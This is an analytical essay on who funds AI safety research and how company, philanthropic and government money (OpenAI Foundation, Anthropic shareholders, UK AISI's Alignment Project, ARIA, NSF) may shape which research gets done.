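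Delaney and colleagues expected companies to go on neglecting model organisms, safety by design and safety when several AI systems interact. But in 2026 Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences and three other funders in a call for research on the last of these, worth up to $10 million in total, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The funders offered up to $1 million per project and had not announced any winners by 1 November. Delaney and colleagues also predicted that companies would take up research on AI control if outsiders showed that it was promising. Mercor, whose platform connects experts with AI developers, lists oversight and control among the interests of its new $5 million safety fund.

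### Grants from companies

The largest AI companies first tried to fund outside researchers together, through the AI Safety Fund. The fund began in October 2023 with a little over $10 million and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which the companies cooperate on safety. A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian said it would shut down, and the Forum took over the running of the fund, so there is now one fewer organisation between the companies and the researchers.

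The fund gave out most of its money in 2024 and 2025. It last announced grantees in December 2025 and now seems to be winding down, with the remaining money going to narrow projects on urgent problems. Even if it had spent all $10 million in those two years, that would have been about $5 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of what Coefficient gave in 2025.

Recent company funding comes with terms that suit the funder. Mercor will support small start-ups only if they don't sell AI training data. In October 2026, Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, promised computing "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety of autonomous AI systems. Researchers may badly need computing, but they can't use it to pay salaries or fund studies of people, so such a gift favours experiments on models. Several AI companies have also contributed to Britain's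 Alignment Project.

### What citations reveal about company money

Researchers have tried to measure the industry's influence on AI research as a whole. An early study by Abdalla and Abdalla compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry. It found that 59 per cent of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to such companies. These ties may include old grants or jobs unrelated to the paper.

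Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, instead used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who funded each paper. The share with company funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. The table gives their citation figures.

| Declared funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
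|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

The h5-index is the largest number h such that h papers from a five-year period have at least h citations each. Gnewuch and Ruas divide it by the number of papers and conclude that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had a high impact, against 4 per cent of those with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. This calculation favours small groups. If every paper has ten citations, the index is 10 for both a group of ten papers and a group of a thousand, but that is 100 per cent of the first group and only 1 per cent of the second. The medians don't have this problem and still show a clear advantage for company-funded papers.

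Despite that advantage, funding is a weak predictor of how often any particular paper is cited. The correlation between funding and citations was 0.133, so funding accounts for about 1.8 per cent of the variation in citations (the square of the correlation), not the 13.3 per cent that Gnewuch and Ruas report.

They also conclude that company-funded research is insular. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than papers with other kinds of funding did. But by the same measure, the gap was even larger for publicly funded and unfunded papers. Company-funded papers drew on a slightly narrower range of fields, with 77 per cent of their citations going to ten fields, against 75 per cent for publicly funded papers and 72 per cent for unfunded ones. Company-funded papers also cited newer work, though the average difference from unfunded papers was only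 about three months.

Acknowledgements are an imperfect record of who funded a paper. A scientist employed by Google has no grant to acknowledge, so some papers from company laboratories may be counted as unfunded. Other papers may not mention gifts of computing or access to a model.

Citations can show whose work other researchers use, but not whether those researchers were free to criticise a sponsor, because a paper that someone was afraid to write has no citations. A company's papers may also be cited often because they are useful. For example, researchers everywhere have used PyTorch, a free programming tool from Meta, and they cite the paper that introduced it. A better test would follow the drug reviews and compare how company-funded and independent papers rate the same AI models. If papers funded by OpenAI rated its models safer than other papers did, but rated competitors' models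 no differently, that would be much stronger evidence of bias.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has far more to give than the companies' joint fund had. In June 2026 it said it was completing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. As of November, AI safety researchers had no way to apply for a grant. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme.

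Work on biological and cyber defences can protect people whichever company's system causes the harm, and it doesn't require OpenAI to change anything. Research on model safety is more likely to lead to conclusions about how OpenAI should build its products, or whether it should release them. Because the foundation hasn't published a list of its grants, outsiders can't tell how it has divided its money between the two.

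A foundation that owns shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest when it funds research that could lower the company's value. Suppose it holds $100 billion in shares and gives $1 million to a researcher, whose findings lower the company's value by 0.1%. The foundation loses $100 million, a hundred times the grant. It may think the knowledge is worth the loss, since its purpose is charitable, but a funder without shares would not face that choice.

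A rich new funder can also weaken other funders by hiring their staff, since the field has few experienced grantmakers. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor by November.

### Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer estimated that these pledges would be worth $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Other employees have pledged shares too. Much of this money may go to global health or animal welfare, and its value will move with the share price. But even a tenth of the founders' pledges, given to AI safety over ten years, would add $378 million a year. That would be 17 per cent of the field's funding if money from other sources stayed at its expected 2026 level.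 Half of the pledges would supply just over 50 per cent.

Some of the organisations that receive this money will also judge Anthropic, by testing its models or proposing laws that would bind it. Employees who give sincerely may still favour certain recipients, because they work with the same colleagues, hear the same arguments and may use the same few advisers. Many of them would consider a group sensible if it improves methods Anthropic already uses and misguided if it wants to halt the training of powerful models, so the first kind of group would grow faster.

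Many employees may have held these views before they owned any shares, but the effect on which groups grow could be much the same.

Pledging shares makes a founder less dependent on the share price, but it gives the charities due to receive them an interest in that price until the shares are sold. A founder with 1.8 per cent of a $380 billion company owns about $6.8 billion in shares. If the price falls by 10 per cent, a founder who keeps the 80 per cent pledge loses about $137 million personally, and the charities lose about $547 million.

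Donors can do a good deal about this by selling shares before they give, letting people with no stake in the company choose the grants, and promising several years of support that doesn't depend on what the recipient publishes. They can also fund their company's critics. Jaan Tallinn, who invested early in Anthropic, already supports strict limits on AI development. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for inspections in which AI companies examine one another's security under independent supervision.

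Tallinn's example shows that a shareholder can pay for work that might reduce the value of his shares. It is weaker evidence about thousands of employees, who have had less time to form views as donors and may still depend on the company for their jobs. Even Tallinn's fund might not support some campaigns against AI companies, because Survival and Flourishing Corp doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

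### Safeguards

Funders and researchers have several ways to limit the industry's influence, and each leaves a different gap.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator refuses fees from the companies it tests | Losing income after a harsh verdict | Reliance on the companies for access to their models |
| A fund refuses money from companies and their staff | Donors with jobs in the industry shaping its grants | Other donors may own shares |
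| A funder gives away its shares | Profit from the companies it has invested in | Personal ties and the donors' other holdings |
| A separate body distributes pooled money | One company choosing its own researchers | Companies can stop contributing |
| A researcher discloses who paid | Readers and contributors not knowing | The sponsor's choice of project |

An evaluator that refuses fees from AI developers doesn't depend on those fees for income, but it still needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. A company that dislikes a report can give another evaluator earlier access the next time. Only a law or a firm public commitment to give evaluators access would remove that threat.

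The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, or political parties active in AI policy. More than a dozen donors in several countries support it, and it says that none of them dominates. These limits suit a fund considering grants for the oversight of AI companies. The rule about AI companies seems to depend on employment, however, and someone who has left a company may still own a fortune in its shares. Astralis will also have to turn down more potential donations as employees grow richer. The founders of Anthropic alone have pledged several hundred times the $100 million or so that Astralis hoped to raise in 2026.

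Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in companies as well as making grants. In October 2026 it announced that it and Good Ventures would by default give all their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient gains nothing when AI policy favours those companies. The foundation says Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

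Coefficient also gives the charity ordinary grants, so it may still have a small interest in the share price, though a much weaker one than if it owned the shares. If the shares gain $50 million in value, the charity needs $50 million less from other donors, and Coefficient could spend more elsewhere. The policy also doesn't cover what Coefficient's donors own personally. Austin Chen suspects that Dustin Moskovitz's fortune is heavily exposed to the value of AI companies, and a rule about new investments doesn't change what he owns.

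Disclosure is the easiest of these safeguards to adopt and to combine with the others. It would have let the FrontierMath mathematicians decide whether to work for OpenAI, though OpenAI would still have owned the problems. Epoch now gets far more from Coefficient than the benchmark probably cost, so it can more easily turn down a company's terms, but it depends heavily on a single philanthropic funder.

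As Anthropic's charitable wealth grows, researchers will be able to test whether such measures work. They could take organisations with similar budgets and records in 2026 and compare how much the companies' shareholders gave over the next five years to those that had called for binding limits on AI companies and to those that had not. A gap would not prove that donors were protecting their shares, because they may disagree with such limits for other reasons. Comparing them with donors who hold similar views on AI but own no shares would help to separate the two explanations.

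## Government and academic calls for AI safety research

Governments don't depend on one couple's fortune or an AI company's share price, so public money might give AI safety researchers more independence. The Alignment Project is a good test of this because a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), leads it, but companies and philanthropists help pay for it. AISI also tests AI companies' models. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants in February 2026 and put the total funding at £27 million. That is about $36 million, or a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025.

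British, Canadian and Australian government agencies support the project. Other backers include philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, venture capital funds, and the companies OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS offered £5 million in cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

### Who wrote the agenda

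UK AISI built its research agenda around two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Its *Our priority research areas* divides these into smaller questions by discipline, so an economist can go straight to the ones about incentives. Applicants could also propose work on questions not on the list. The call was therefore much closer to the broad end of specified calls than to the narrow end, and the Air Force evidence is more encouraging for broad calls.

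In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, UK AISI said it chose areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated, but acknowledged that it described some areas in more detail because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them. Many of the alignment questions concerned debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers. Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate, was AISI's chief scientist when the project began. He now leads Resolution, which received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. Public and philanthropic money can therefore support the ideas of the same few scientists.

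Seven outside advisers guide the project's research focus, and several have ties to its backers or to other AI safety funders. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a major Coefficient grantee, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* points out that Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. He also has a grant from Schmidt Sciences. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest when it assesses applications. People with no ties to the field would know less about it, so it is more useful to ask whether advisers stay out of decisions that affect their own organisations than whether they have ties.

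### Where most applicants lost

The selection process had three main steps:

1. Applicants described their problem and proposed solution in up to 500 words. AISI's "research sponsors", who are experts in the relevant areas, reviewed these short applications.
2. The sponsors helped shortlisted applicants to improve their proposals over about three or four weeks.
3. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions.

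UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors could not sit on the final panel because they might favour proposals they had worked on. This rule is sensible, but most applicants never reached the panel. More than 800 applied, 101 were shortlisted and 60 won funding, so at least 94 per cent of rejections came in the first step. The timetable allowed only a week between the deadline and the first results. If AISI kept to it, the sponsors had to assess more than 100 applications a day between them.

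Proposals had to meet five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver. This can disadvantage unusual work. If a good but unusual proposal has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each criterion, and the judgements are independent, it has only a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of meeting all five. A funder would reject fewer such proposals if it let an outstanding score on one criterion make up for a poor score on another.

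The actionability test could also discourage critics. In *How to apply*, UK AISI asks applicants to consider how their research fits the needs of industry or regulators. A proof that a popular safety method can't work may be very useful to regulators, but a company that relies on the method would probably welcome it less. AISI did say it had no preference between theoretical and experimental studies, which should have helped researchers who wanted to attempt such a proof.

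### What the backers can influence

Each backer may score full applications by its own criteria and set its own grant terms. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR supports four of the projects, all Canadian, with up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The British government funds another project at Germany's ELLIS Institute. The backers therefore share applications and expert reviews without pooling all their money for someone else to allocate.

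OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the money didn't influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects the fund could support. The timing partly supports this. Applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI announced its contribution, so few applicants could have shaped their proposals to please it. Anthropic and AWS, however, were backers from the start.

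Dividing the total by the number of grants gives an average of about £450,000 per project, so OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12 projects. If a backer chose 12 projects that the others would have funded anyway, the others could spend their money on the next 12, and the backer's preferences would make little difference. Its preferences would matter much more if it chose projects that no one else wanted to fund.

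OpenAI may have more influence over AISI itself. AISI needs companies' permission to test unreleased models, and losing OpenAI's contribution would remove a fifth of the project's money. Nothing indicates that OpenAI has threatened to withhold either, but relying on the company for both access and grant money gives AISI more to lose by offending it.

Applicants also couldn't be sure of their right to publish. AISI said that any restrictions would depend on the research and its funding source, and told researchers to check the requirements before releasing results. Deciding case by case may be reasonable for research that could help someone attack an AI system, but AISI could have promised a right to publish other work from the outset. Grantees own what they produce, but they must give the project a free worldwide licence to use it, which the project can extend to others.

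### Who could apply and who won

The Alignment Project was open to universities, non-profits and companies anywhere in the world. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* welcomed people who had only begun to explore the subject, but AISI warned that applicants without evidence of past research were less likely to succeed. Lead applicants needed an employment contract with the organisation hosting their research, though independent researchers could apply if AISI matched them with a host. The smallest grant was normally £50,000, so the programme was a poor substitute for the Long-Term Future Fund's small grants to beginners.

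The payment rules also favour established institutions. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported its progress. A project that spends £450,000 over 18 months averages £25,000 a month, which its host has to cover before AISI pays. A university can usually do this, but a new non-profit may not be able to. AISI can make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the winning projects from eight countries. Stanford University has at least three of the 60 winning projects. In one, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the training of AI models more predictable. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two others, a mathematical model of how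 training can produce a dangerous system and a study of the data that AI systems need in order to reflect people's honest preferences.

Some winners bring methods from outside computer science. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the economics of rules and information to the control of AI systems. Among other questions, they are studying whether developers can influence a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets. Researchers at the ELLIS Institute (2026) are studying whether AI models can detect when someone is testing them, a problem closer to existing safety research. Their grant supports five full-time researchers for two years.

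At least some of the money went to people philanthropists had already supported. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Ganguli among the recipients of $16.6 million in grants in 2022. Schmidt Sciences had supported Bengio's safety research before LawZero won its grant. But a researcher who is funded again may be pursuing a different idea. Ganguli's 2022 grant was for interpretability, while his new project concerns the training process. The Alignment Project was also designed to cover a wider range of disciplines, seeking proposals from economics, cognitive science and several other fields, whereas the earlier call was only for work with deep learning systems.

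Two known overlaps are too few to show how often the Alignment Project funded newcomers. AISI could find out by checking all its applicants, including those it rejected, against earlier philanthropic grants. Suppose that 80 of 800 applicants had received such grants and won 15 of the 60 awards. Newcomers would have won three-quarters of the awards, but their success rate would have been 6 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for previously funded applicants. The gap could reflect better proposals, familiarity with the agenda or reviewers' trust in known names.

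AISI has also funded 20 projects on wider risks to society, with grants of up to £200,000 in areas such as healthcare and financial markets, according to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Canada separates research scientists propose, which CIFAR manages, from projects the government directs through its National Research Council, as the Government of Canada (2025) explains. One of the scientist-led projects, on misinformation and public understanding of AI, includes a researcher from FAR.AI, another major Coefficient grantee. So public programmes can widen the range of topics while still employing people from organisations philanthropists built up.

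### One director's thesis at ARIA

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), one of the Alignment Project's backers, gives individual programme directors much more power. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, designed its Safeguarded AI programme around a single technical thesis. The aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and mathematical proofs to check and limit the risks of other AI systems. ARIA hoped to offer quantitative safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

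The programme had three parts. The first would create tools for describing the world mathematically and checking proofs. In the second, a dedicated organisation would develop the machine learning the system needed. The third would apply the results to practical problems. ARIA also sought social scientists, lawyers and political scientists to study how society could govern the technology. So a director with a firm thesis can still bring in several disciplines, but they all have to contribute to the same plan.

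In April 2025 ARIA issued a call for the first phase of the machine-learning part. It stopped the second phase later that year, shortly before applications closed. The director explained that general AI models were improving so fast that he expected many of the capabilities he had planned to fund to arrive anyway (ARIA, 2025). He thought ARIA would probably choose no team. When he mentioned this to the agency's chief technology officer and the programme's technical specialist, the technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once.

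Teams preparing bids lost the chance to win, and much of their work may have been wasted. But finishing the bids would have taken even more of their time if ARIA was going to reject them all. ARIA also said publicly that the decision didn't reflect the quality of their proposals. Good Ventures had given its grantees a similar assurance in 2024.

In 2026, ARIA made further changes, expanding its work on tools and moving the main focus of the applications part towards cybersecurity, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports. This gave teams working on tools a larger role. A team using the methods for energy or medicine could fall outside the programme's main focus, although ARIA still describes such uses as valuable. Dalrymple became a technical adviser. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* supports the new direction with an example in which an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit,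 a job that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

A committee might have taken months to make these changes, and by then the original plan could have been badly out of date. But when a director can change plans this quickly, applicants have to predict the director's decisions as well as judge the quality of their own proposals. If a team has a 20 per cent chance of winning a call that goes ahead, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the director cancels it, the team's overall chance is 12 per cent. If applying takes effort worth 15 per cent of the award, that effort is worth more than the team can expect to win. A funder could reduce applicants' losses by asking for very short proposals first, or by paying finalists for their time.

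Plans for the Alignment Project also changed, for reasons that are less clear. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now carries a notice that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. An academic who turned down other work to prepare for the second round would have been no better off than one waiting for a philanthropist to decide whether to fund them.

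### Philanthropic money in academic form

Schmidt Sciences, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, also funds academic research through calls for proposals. By July 2025 its AI Safety Science programme had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects, an average of at least $370,000 per project. Grants of this size suit a university laboratory better than someone who needs funding for a few months to try out an idea.

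Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others issued a similar call in 2026 for research on safety among multiple AI systems. Academic researchers can bring outside scrutiny and methods that the AI safety community lacks. But the donors still choose the subject, and the money is still private when university researchers receive it. A researcher who thinks interacting AI systems pose no special danger has little to propose, even if the reviewers are fair.

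Philanthropic money can also pass through a public agency. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme that it funded together with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The programme was for research on making systems that learn from data safe even in unexpected conditions, including methods for monitoring their behaviour and inspecting their internal workings. The NSF's reviewers made their own judgements, separate from those of Open Philanthropy's staff, so a researcher whom Open Philanthropy had rejected could have had a second chance. But counting all the money as public would understate how much the field relied on Moskovitz and Tuna.

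### Whether public money is neutral

When the British government announced its grants for alignment research, it said that progress would increase confidence in AI and help more people to adopt it. Its AI minister called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". Research that makes a system trustworthy directly serves the goal of adoption, but research showing that nobody should deploy the system serves the government's purposes only if it also values the warning. Grantees also can't spend the money on lobbying, which is a normal rule for public grants, so a researcher who wants to campaign for a ban needs another funder.

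Governments also decide which harms their safety funding covers. When the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, it said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers who study discrimination by AI systems therefore have less reason to expect funding from AISI, and some philanthropists are also reluctant to support their work.

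The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for a research programme on understanding AI systems, controlling them and protecting them from attack, led by DARPA with help from the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal centre that tests AI models. The plan directed the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. These measures favour research on technical control and make official guidance less useful to people who study fairness.

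AI Forge brings DARPA, the NSF and the federal centre together in 2026. If DARPA's programme managers select the projects, AI Forge will have many of the strengths and weaknesses of Safeguarded AI. If the NSF's outside reviewers select them, it will depend less on one person's forecast but will probably be slower to change direction.

President Trump increased political control over federal grants of all kinds in August 2025 with an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*. It requires senior political appointees to oversee the review of funding calls and awards. Agencies may still consult expert reviewers, but must treat their recommendations as advice and may not routinely defer to them. Where relevant, awards must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". The order also directs agencies to seek terms that let them end a grant when it no longer serves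 their priorities or the national interest.

These rules could affect researchers' freedom even if officials seldom use them. If an agency had a 15 per cent chance of ending a grant early each year, a three-year grant would have a 61 per cent chance (0.85³) of running to the end. If researchers think that criticising government policy raises the risk, some will choose safer subjects. Defenders of the order can reply that voters elect a president to set priorities but do not elect reviewers or philanthropists. That is a good argument for letting elected officials choose broad goals, but a weaker one for letting their appointees overrule experts on individual projects.

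Courts have limited some of the government's attempts to cancel research grants, though the main rulings concern cancellations that began before the order. In June 2025 a federal judge ordered the NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers. In August the Supreme Court let the National Institutes of Health go ahead with many cancellations, because it thought researchers seeking their money probably had to sue in a different court. Researchers who eventually win such cases may still lose their staff while they wait.

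The order's effect on AI research is hard to separate from that of earlier policy. In April 2025, four months before Trump signed the order, the NSF said it had terminated awards that didn't match its priorities, including some on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. Those categories could include studies of bias in AI and of AI-generated falsehoods. Technical safety research was less exposed, since the White House had asked for more of it. Measuring the order's own effect would require comparing funding for fairness and technical safety research before and after August 2025, and counting the proposals that researchers stopped submitting.

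One part of the order could help newcomers, because it directs agencies to spread grants among many recipients instead of favouring "repeat players". Philanthropists in AI safety could usefully adopt that rule. But the order also requires new recipients to fit the president's priorities, so agencies could fund more institutions while supporting a narrower range of views.
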